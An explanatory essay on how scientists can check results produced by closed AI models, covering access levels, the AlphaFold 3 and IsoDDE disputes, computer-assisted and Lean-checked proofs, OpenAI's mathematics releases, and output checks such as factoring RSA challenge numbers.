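# Checking science produced by AI models that outsiders cannot use

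## What does it mean to check a scientific claim, and what does a closed model prevent?

Independent checking means that scientists who had no part in a piece of research test whether its conclusions hold. They rerun the calculations, repeat the experiment, or test another prediction that follows from the claim. AI models now produce many of the claims that need checking, including protein structures, drug candidates and mathematical proofs. Some of the strongest of these models are closed, which means that outsiders cannot inspect their weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds), code or reasoning, and sometimes cannot even query them. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, first appeared in a journal without its code.

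How much checking a closed model prevents depends on what the claim is about. Outsiders can often test a claim about the world, such as that a molecule binds to a certain protein, without using the model. It is much harder for them to test a claim about the model itself, such as that it is right nine times out of ten.

### Reproduction, replication and the output check

Scientific fields use the two main words for checking inconsistently, and some use them in exactly opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) proposed definitions for all of science. Reproducibility there means obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with data of its own. (The badges that the Association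 for Computing Machinery introduced for its papers in 2016 had the words the other way round, so a reader of computer science should look twice.)

Suppose a company uses a closed model to analyze growth records for 10,000 compounds and reports that one of them, compound A, halves the growth of a certain bacterium. To reproduce the finding, a second team would run the same model with the same settings on the same records and check whether it gets the same figure for compound A. A match would show that the company reported its computation correctly, but compound A might still not work, because a broken incubator could have spoiled the original cultures and the rerun would use the same faulty records. To replicate the finding, the second team would grow fresh cultures with and without compound A and measure them. With AI models, it makes sense to count analysis by a separately built method as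 replication too, since a second team's own model may expose a mistake in the first one even on old data.

The rerun needs the company's records and its model. The replication with fresh cultures needs only the name of the compound, so it is also an output check, which tests a claim using what the model produced, without access to the model. Some output checks need no new data. For example, if the model had returned two factors of a 200-digit number, anyone could check them by multiplying.

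Reproduction and replication also have different standards. The National Academies expect a rerun to match the original result almost bit for bit in many cases, whereas replication is a matter of degree, and a failed replication may point to an unknown effect instead of a mistake. They name proprietary data and code as an obstacle to reproduction. They also observe that researchers make many small decisions about data and settings that affect the result, and that most researchers never record them. AI adds more of these decisions. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether authors used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes a short record, kept during the work, that others could check.

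*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), is the classic account of why checking matters. It describes norms that scientists hold each other to, and two of them apply directly to closed models. Under common ownership, a finding belongs to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit, which makes secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Organised scepticism means suspending judgement on a claim until it has faced empirical and logical scrutiny. Scepticism depends on common ownership, because nobody can scrutinise what they cannot see. Merton thought such scrutiny explained why he saw so little fraud in science. He found no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought it more plausible that they behaved well because fellow experts could check their results. His view of the fraud rate now looks too optimistic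 (the National Academies list fraud among the causes of failed replication), but the mechanism he described does not depend on fraud being that rare. A third norm, that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria whatever its source, is also harder to follow when the main evidence for a result is the reputation of the company that announced it.

Carly Strasser, who has long worked in open science, endorses the biologist Casey Greene's view that rigour is the goal and openness is the way to reach it in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* (2026). If they are right, the main question about a closed model is which kinds of rigour are still possible without openness.

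### Predictors and calibration

Some AI systems take actions, such as writing and running code. A predictor only answers questions about the world, using probabilities. For example, it might give a 70% chance that compound A will also work in mice. It derives its answers from its world model, the part of the system that represents how the world works. In roughly the same way, a weather service derives its published chance of rain from a simulated atmosphere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor called Scientist AI, which would be designed to have no goals of its own.

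A single probability is nearly impossible to refute. If a predictor gives compound A a 70% chance of working in mice and the compound fails, that result is still consistent with the prediction. Outsiders can instead test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims to which it gave 90% should turn out true. To test this, the checker needs a long series of answers with their outcomes, and needs to know that nobody has removed the wrong ones.

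### Levels of access

Between total secrecy and full release lie several arrangements, and each permits different tests.

| What outsiders can reach | What they can test |
|---|---|
| An announcement only | Whether the claim fits what is already known |
| Published outputs | The claims themselves, by calculation, proof or experiment; calibration, if the developer publishes enough predictions and leaves none out |
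| Queries | The system's behaviour on inputs that outsiders choose |
| Supervised inspection | Internal probabilities and some or all internal workings, on the developer's terms |
| Full weights | Exact reruns of a fixed version, and any study of its internals |
| Weights and training records | Whether the model had already seen the answers, and how its data shaped its behaviour |

Most of the careful work on levels of access concerns audits for harmful behaviour, but the same distinctions apply to checking science. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer). Grey-box access is anything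 in between.

The main advantage of queries over published outputs is that outsiders choose the examples. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit partly because auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen and observe how the actual system responds. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so, as Casper and colleagues argue, queries are unreliable for finding failures outside the usual test sets. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

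Supervised inspection of a model can be thorough. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which outsiders run any analysis they like on the model through an interface, without receiving the weights. In their comparison of techniques, this allows everything that having the weights allows, except copying them. If the developer agrees to it, this access would often be enough for a scientist who wants to know how a model reached a prediction.

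A model's weights do not come with a list of its training data. If the test questions were in that data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill, and a researcher with only the weights may be unable to tell. Casper and colleagues put training records, along with code and documentation, in a category separate from white-box access, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as part of it. A developer's offer of "white-box access" therefore may or may not include the training data.

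### Why developers restrict access

The case for restriction is strongest in biology. A chatbot can decline a dangerous request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that models built on biological data do not represent intent and cannot refuse, so most of the safety burden falls on outside controls, including rules about who may use the model and for what. Pressure for restriction comes from scientists as well as companies. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

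OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a current example of structured access, a compromise in which a developer gives chosen people limited, supervised use of a model instead of releasing it. GPT-Rosalind is a model for biology and drug discovery. To use it, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure setting. The programme began with business customers in the United States in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide that September. Sceptics outside a qualifying organisation cannot query the model and have to work from what others publish.

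The second reason is the risk of theft, which applies to the access that checkers want most. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that outsiders can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. With access to its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights), they may be able to recover internal parameters or even weights. Details of the training data could help competitors copy the method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak information and that secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms can probably contain the risk. However, that judgement covers a small number of vetted evaluators and offers little reassurance about general release.

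A company that has paid to train a model also has a commercial reason not to share it with rivals. Merton called common ownership of knowledge incompatible with treating technology as private property, and quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) gives both commercial value and fear of misuse as reasons why some developers publish only part of the method behind a biological tool. An outsider usually cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

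The reasons for keeping a model closed do not all justify the same restrictions. Fear of misuse is a reason to limit who may ask about pathogens, but hardly a reason to hide which version of the model produced a published result. Fear of theft is a reason to keep the weights on a secure server, but outsiders could still run many supervised queries. Only commercial interest gives a reason to restrict nearly everything, and it is the reason scientists should defer to least.

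The same dispute arises in mathematics, where danger is mostly not a factor. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that the wider community cannot use. Correctness was only part of the group's concern. Under the norms it defends, a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. But an AI can now produce an argument that the person who prompted it can neither follow nor verify. Checking the output can establish that a theorem is true without resolving this problem.

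### What survives when the model is closed

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic treatment of the problem so far in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. They sort research by what the researcher wants to conclude, and assess whether a closed model is adequate in each case. They define a closed model as one that accepts and returns text through a hidden process, so their verdicts assume that outsiders can at least query the model, and outsiders who cannot are in a worse position.

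Two kinds of conclusion remain sound even when the model is closed. One is the existence proof. If a closed system has performed a task once under good observation, then some system can perform it, whatever is inside. The other is a candidate solution that people can verify for themselves, such as a mathematical proof. Compound A is another example, since whether the cultures grow does not depend on where the suggestion came from.

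Checking becomes difficult when the conclusion is about the model itself, such as how well it performs, whether it beats another, or why it behaves as it does. Michaelov and colleagues identify three obstacles. One is the versioning problem, in which a product's name may cover several different systems over time. On one test of identifying prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the measurement. Researchers can report the version and date they used, but this mostly tells readers when not to expect the same behaviour. A developer could solve much of the problem by letting users choose an exact version and guaranteeing access to old ones, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did both with credible assurances.

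The credit assignment problem arises because answers rarely come from a language model alone. Hidden instructions, filters, web search and calculators may all contribute, and a model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one. Similarly, a run of good forecasts might reflect a sound world model or a search tool that found other people's forecasts, and the outputs look the same either way. Outsiders could still grade the complete product if its version did not change, but they could not tell which part was responsible for its performance.

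The third obstacle is restricted information. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and most methods for judging its confidence use those probabilities. Users of a closed model usually see only the text. Michaelov and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which a user can ask the model how likely its second-choice diagnosis is, but the figure it writes may not match the probability it computed. Not having the computed probabilities is a serious loss for anyone studying the model's inner workings, but it matters less for calibration as defined above, because researchers can compare the written figures with what happened to the patients.

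Researchers can therefore evaluate and compare closed models "only in principle", as the paper puts it, and cannot study their internal mechanisms at all. Open weights remove most of these difficulties, though questions about the effect of training data may still require the data. The paper advises researchers to use an open-weight model where one will serve, and reviewers to reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from a closed one. It also addresses the objection that only closed models may have the best capabilities, replying that such claims should not be taken at face value without convincing evidence against these threats. That is a fair answer for someone measuring models, but it has little force for a chemist who wants good candidates and can test each one, because a better source of suggestions is useful even if nobody can prove that it is better.

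Claims about the world are also harder to separate from claims about the model when testing is slow. A laboratory can test compound A in days, but nobody can quickly test a prediction that a drug will prevent dementia twenty years from now. Anyone who acts on that prediction before then is relying on the model's past record. That record is an evaluation of the model, and people can trust it only as far as they can be sure that the same system is still giving the answers.

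## Have scientists accepted results they could not reproduce?

Scientists have often used and believed results they could not reproduce, sometimes within a day of the announcement. They have usually taken longer to treat such results as established, and in most cases somebody first found another way to check them.

Scientists can accept a result by using it, believing it or treating it as established. They use a result when they act on it without settling whether it is true, as when a chemist orders a compound because a model suggested it and then tests it. They believe a result when they think it is probably true. They treat it as established when they let other work rest on it without checking it again. Researchers then cite it as a premise, textbooks print it, and its authors get jobs and prizes for it. A chemist may use a suggestion that she expects to fail, because testing it takes little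 effort. A mathematician may be sure that a theorem is true but refuse to build on it until a referee has read the proof. A bad suggestion wastes an experiment, but an error that a field treats as established can spread into everything built on it.

### AlphaFold 3

In 2021, Google DeepMind released open code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Johnson (2024) recounts in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that hundreds of academic groups verified it. One such test was the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that nobody has yet seen. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind built with its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code.

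Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and did not get it, according to a protest letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. They then published the revised paper without letting him review it, the biotechnology magazine GEN reported.

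Readers got no code, only pseudocode (a description of the algorithm's steps that a computer cannot run) and access to a web server. The server allowed each user ten predictions a day, later twenty, and only for non-commercial purposes. It also limited small molecules to a fixed list, so outsiders could not use it to test one of the paper's central claims, that the model could make predictions for new drug-like molecules.

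On 14 May, ten scientists, including Dunbrack and the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz, sent their letter to *Nature*. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, and pointed out that nobody could fully validate the resulting code against the original with such limited access. More than 1,000 people had signed by 28 May, the date of the final version, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024).

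Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal's policy allows exceptions, that editors consider matters such as biosecurity when granting them, and that pseudocode supports reproducibility in such cases. An editorial on 22 May argued that journals should work with companies to publish more of their research, because private money pays for most of the world's research and much of it never reaches a peer-reviewed journal.

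Biosecurity was a weak reason in this case. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had told a *Nature* reporter that the company did not want to compromise Isomorphic's commercial drug discovery. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Johnson adds that DeepMind had already partly released a model with possible unsafe uses. In 2023, it published the source code for AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but held back parts of the model.

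Most of the critics seem to have believed the result. Wankowicz told GEN that scientists wanted access because "we know that this is probably really good science". Nobody outside had verified AlphaFold 3, so that belief presumably came from AlphaFold 2's record. Biologists also used the server from the start. But the signatories disputed the paper's standing. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford wrote that companies owe nobody their code, but that without it the article was an advertisement, or at best a white paper. On this view, a journal should not certify a result as established if its own reviewers could not test it.

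Kohli and Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg promised to release the model for academic use within six months. DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, when it published the code for non-commercial use and invited academics to apply for the weights.

Other groups had meanwhile started to build their own versions. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began from the pseudocode and, with a large consortium, launched OpenFold3 in October 2025, about seventeen months after the paper. The model is open source, and companies may use it too. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Wankowicz says earlier rebuilds came close to AlphaFold 3 but did not match it exactly. Woody Sherman, chair of the OpenFold executive committee, attributes the gap to settings and tricks that are in the creators' heads but not in the code or the supplement.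 His team did its best to copy the original, but some differences remain.

Even an imperfect copy is good evidence that a published method works roughly as described, if the copy was built separately and nearly matches the original's accuracy. If others can retrain the copy, they can also run experiments on questions that the original paper left open. AlQuraishi's earlier rebuild of AlphaFold 2 could predict the rough geometry of beta sheets after training only on alpha helices (two common structures within proteins), and he takes this as a sign that the method works well on unfamiliar shapes. Wankowicz concludes from the same rebuild that AlphaFold 2 memorises structures and uses them to predict similar proteins.

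Outside testing also exposed a weakness in AlphaFold 3. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of how well models handle binding sites and molecules unlike those in their training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026) itself acknowledges that benchmarks revealed a gap in AlphaFold 3's accuracy on such cases. Outsiders could not have run this kind of test on the 2024 server, because it accepted only molecules on its list.

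### IsoDDE

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic used that finding to present a successor, a drug-design system called IsoDDE. It has kept the system to itself, and its 27-page technical report gives little idea of how to achieve similar results. According to the company, IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses. On a difficult set of antibodies, it produces highly accurate structures 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from MIT. It also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to a protein more accurately than slower physics-based methods.

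Scientists reacted to IsoDDE with admiration and some frustration. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes AlQuraishi, who had criticised the AlphaFold 3 paper, calling IsoDDE a major advance but saying "we know nothing of the details". Its results on molecules far from its training data impressed him most, and he inferred that the company must have done something new. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals was less sure, because Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures and nobody outside could tell how much such data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still improving its results with public data. He called IsoDDE's scores a new baseline to match and then pass.

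So researchers believed the scores, and at least one rival team took them as its target. Del Alamo and Corso disagree about why the system works, which outsiders cannot determine from the report.

The scores also deserve some caution. Isomorphic ran the tests itself, on benchmarks whose answers were already public. One was a binding task from the 2024 round of CASP, where the original entrants made their predictions blind. A company that scores itself on the same task two years later is in an easier position, however careful it is. The most striking example in the announcement has the same limitation. For 15 years researchers had thought drugs had one main place to attach to the protein cereblon. An experiment published in 2026 found a second, hidden site, and Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE located both sites from the protein's sequence alone. That prediction would have been excellent evidence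 if the company had published it before the experiment, but because it was published afterwards, readers have to trust that nothing about the new site had reached the system or influenced the choice of example.

The public evidence for IsoDDE's accuracy still appears to come from Isomorphic. The company's partners, which include Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, can test IsoDDE's suggestions in their own laboratories, but they have little reason to share what they learn with competitors. Their findings also might not apply to the published scores. Jaderberg says the company has developed versions for its partners that differ from the one in the report and use different data.

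IsoDDE also lends some support to *Nature*'s editorial. The critics of 2024 wanted the journal to refuse a paper without code. Two years later the same company bypassed the journal and published less about its method, and leading scientists still endorsed its work in the press. A journal's refusal evidently does little harm to a company with this record, though this does not prove that stricter journals drive companies away.

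### The four-colour and Kepler proofs

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about results that no person can check by reading. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the theorem changed the meaning of "proof", because mathematicians were relying on something like an experiment.

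Most mathematicians accepted the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, though some worried less about the computer's part than about the long part that people were supposed to check by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof and gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had ever verified the handwritten part in full. The field had treated the theorem as established for about twenty years, although perhaps no one had checked the whole argument. The four wrote a simpler proof, with 633 configurations and a new program, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

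Mathematicians were more cautious about the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of text with a large body of computer code and data. After several years, the twelve referees appointed by the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005. Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty and led a project to write a formal proof, which was completed in 2014.

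In both cases mathematicians believed the result early, and a second proof or a formal one removed the remaining doubt. Appel, Haken and Hales used computer calculations as steps in the proof, so a reader who doubted the calculations had to repeat them. By contrast, when a closed AI model writes a proof, the written proof contains the whole argument. As far as correctness is concerned, closed models should therefore cause less trouble in mathematics than the older programs did.

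### OpenAI's mathematics releases

Scientists can check some results with almost no difficulty, even when they cannot use the model that produced them. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture implies that any map built from polynomials can be reversed if it passes a certain test. Alpöge's map passes the test, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Anyone can confirm this with a few lines of arithmetic. Other mathematicians validated the result and were writing about it within a day, according to *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026).

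OpenAI's releases met more resistance, even where the proofs were certainly right. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an unreleased model, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts still accused the company of research misconduct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

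Checking the proof cannot settle a dispute like that. It can show whether the theorem is true, but the evidence about where its ideas came from is in the developer's records. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) treat these two questions separately in *AI and Mathematical Research*. They say the requirements for correctness are the same whatever tool a mathematician uses, and they also call for default protection of unpublished research and a ban on exploiting privileged access to it.

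More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI (AGMAI). One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its nine members take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they may say, apart from confidentiality requirements. He also complained of a torrent of misinformation about the group. Over 600 people answered AGMAI's survey on how companies should release results.

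On 6 October, a week after *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* was published, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the group's main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help it develop tools for science |
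| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Prompts and summaries for ten results; an average computing cost |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| Deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository, while it looks for alternatives |
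| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

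Some mathematicians believed the biggest result at once. It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which holds that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. The model proved that none of them lies beyond a fixed distance from that line, whereas earlier work had ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. (A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.) Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). He had good grounds, because the paper came with a Lean proof and an outsider had rerun the check within days (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard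 definition, so there was little chance that it meant something other than what was claimed. A follow-up paper had also already appeared.

The rest of the release varied widely. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. That is roughly 235 full solutions from 4,000 attempts, or about 6%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and had repaired fourteen others by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because few people had yet read most of the papers.

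The withdrawals show why mathematicians are careful about what they treat as established. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one manuscript contained a single sign error, and the other two were withdrawn because they used its construction. Other papers in the release depend on each other in the same way. The model's 62-page answer to a famous question, whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release, so a reader would have to check those as well to verify the theorem. Both were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

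Checking is also hard when nobody can follow the text. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said the paper would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Lee points out that mathematicians have long settled what is true by consensus, and that referees may need years to check a long technical paper. A few hundred such papers in one day would keep referees busy for a very long time.

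The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained instead that OpenAI's account would never pass peer review, because it disclosed nothing about the model's design or training and too little about the procedure (Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). He also wrote that the failure rate was unknown, which is only partly right given the figure of 4,000 attempts. His main argument is that without the missing details, nobody can tell whether the system is a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of a field in which computers can check the answers. That is a reasonable objection to claims about the model's abilities, but it gives no reason to doubt a theorem with a complete Lean proof.

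### New rules for papers and jobs

By late 2026, the institutions that decide what counts as a contribution had started to respond. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. They concluded that formal proof should supplement existing practice, and that universities must change what they reward because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is changing quickly (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)).

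STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further and adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

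The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty had taken a similar approach to hiring. They urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

Both measures target a problem that open weights would not solve. Even if STOC's authors could rerun the model that wrote their proofs, they might not understand the proofs. A video or an interview tests whether they do, and a cap on the number of papers reduces the reward for quantity. Neither measure does much to show that a theorem is true, so the conference still needs referees or formal proofs.

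### Hardwig on trust

Most scientists who rely on a result have never reproduced it, even when they could. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe a claim, then A has good reason to believe it too, even without B's evidence. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of a subatomic particle. No author had the time or expertise to do all the work, and some would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. So either people can know things without personally having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them. Hardwig found both options more sensible than concluding that nobody knew the result.

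In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that anyone who relies on another person's claim must trust that person to be truthful, competent, conscientious and a good judge of the limits of their own knowledge. He doubted that peer review and replication could replace this trust, because reviewers seldom see the underlying data and scientists get little credit for repeating an experiment.

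The argument extends fairly well to a company's scientists. AlQuraishi had reason to think that Isomorphic's researchers were competent and that their benchmark scores were real, since the people behind AlphaFold have a strong record. The company's commercial interest is a reason to trust the scores somewhat less, as readers do with a drug trial that the manufacturer paid for. But Isomorphic describes its announcement as a glimpse of a subset of IsoDDE's capabilities, so even outsiders who trust the reported results can learn little from them about what the company left out.

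The argument fits less well when B is the model. Isomorphic's scientists may know that IsoDDE is usually right without knowing why it gave a particular answer. Relying on that answer is more like relying on an instrument than on a colleague, and it has to be justified by IsoDDE's record on similar cases. A predictor's calibration would then take the place of B's good judgement about the limits of their knowledge. If nobody at the company understands a proof, there may be no person who knows the reasons for believing it. A Lean proof removes this difficulty because it makes its author's character irrelevant.

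A bigger difference between Hardwig's case and a closed model is who can check the work. Each of the 99 authors relied on the others, but other physicists could question any part of the work, and many of them had no stake in its success. Even at a collider that no one else can build, separate teams check each other. When only one company can examine a model, everyone who could find an error works for that company or needs its permission to look. So although Hardwig's argument justifies a scientist in relying on colleagues for checks she cannot make herself, it does not justify a whole field in relying on one organisation for checks that nobody else can make.

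AlphaFold 3 suggests that scientists benefit from being able to check a model even if few of them do it. Only a few of its users needed to run a systematic test for everyone to learn that it struggles with unfamiliar molecules, which affects how far a chemist should rely on it. A defender of closed models could cite Hardwig's observation that scientists rarely replicate each other's work, and argue that they lose little when a company makes replication impossible. But no outsider can run the same test on IsoDDE, so other scientists can't learn its weaknesses that way.

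## Which AI results can be checked from the output alone?

Output checks work best when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with factors and formal proofs. Anyone with a computer can confirm that a closed model has factored a number correctly, even if outsiders cannot search the model for weaknesses, as is the case with Isomorphic's IsoDDE. Laboratory results are harder to check, because the output usually includes somebody's interpretation of the measurements.

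### Finding and checking

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 24 divisions, because the smaller one, 89, is the 24th prime. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

The gap widens as the numbers grow, and RSA encryption depends on it. RSA's promoters published challenge numbers for others to factor, to gauge how secure the method is. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260 (260 digits, or 862 bits) with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 using Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

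In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that breaking an 862-bit RSA key is about as hard as breaking a 74-bit symmetric key, which has 2⁷⁴ (roughly 19 sextillion) possible values. A computer can check Lu's answer in a fraction of a second. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) prints the larger factor, so anyone can divide RSA-260 by it and confirm that the remainder is zero.

Somebody else chose the number long ago, which matters because anyone can multiply two large primes and then announce that they have factored the product. The division also leaves much unconfirmed, including how much of the work Devin did and what the computing cost. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. That may well be right, but it is an estimate about larger numbers, and the factors of RSA-896 do not prove it.

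A counterexample is easy to check. Hammersley describes how Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with links that ran the arithmetic on a public website. Showing that a conjecture is true in infinitely many cases requires a proof, which is slow to check if it is long and written in ordinary prose. A formal proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check it quickly.

### How a computer checks a proof

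Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A claim that "the proof is checked in Lean" can mislead. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, explained how to test such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The reader has to check the statement first, because a computer can confirm that code proves a statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is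 false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

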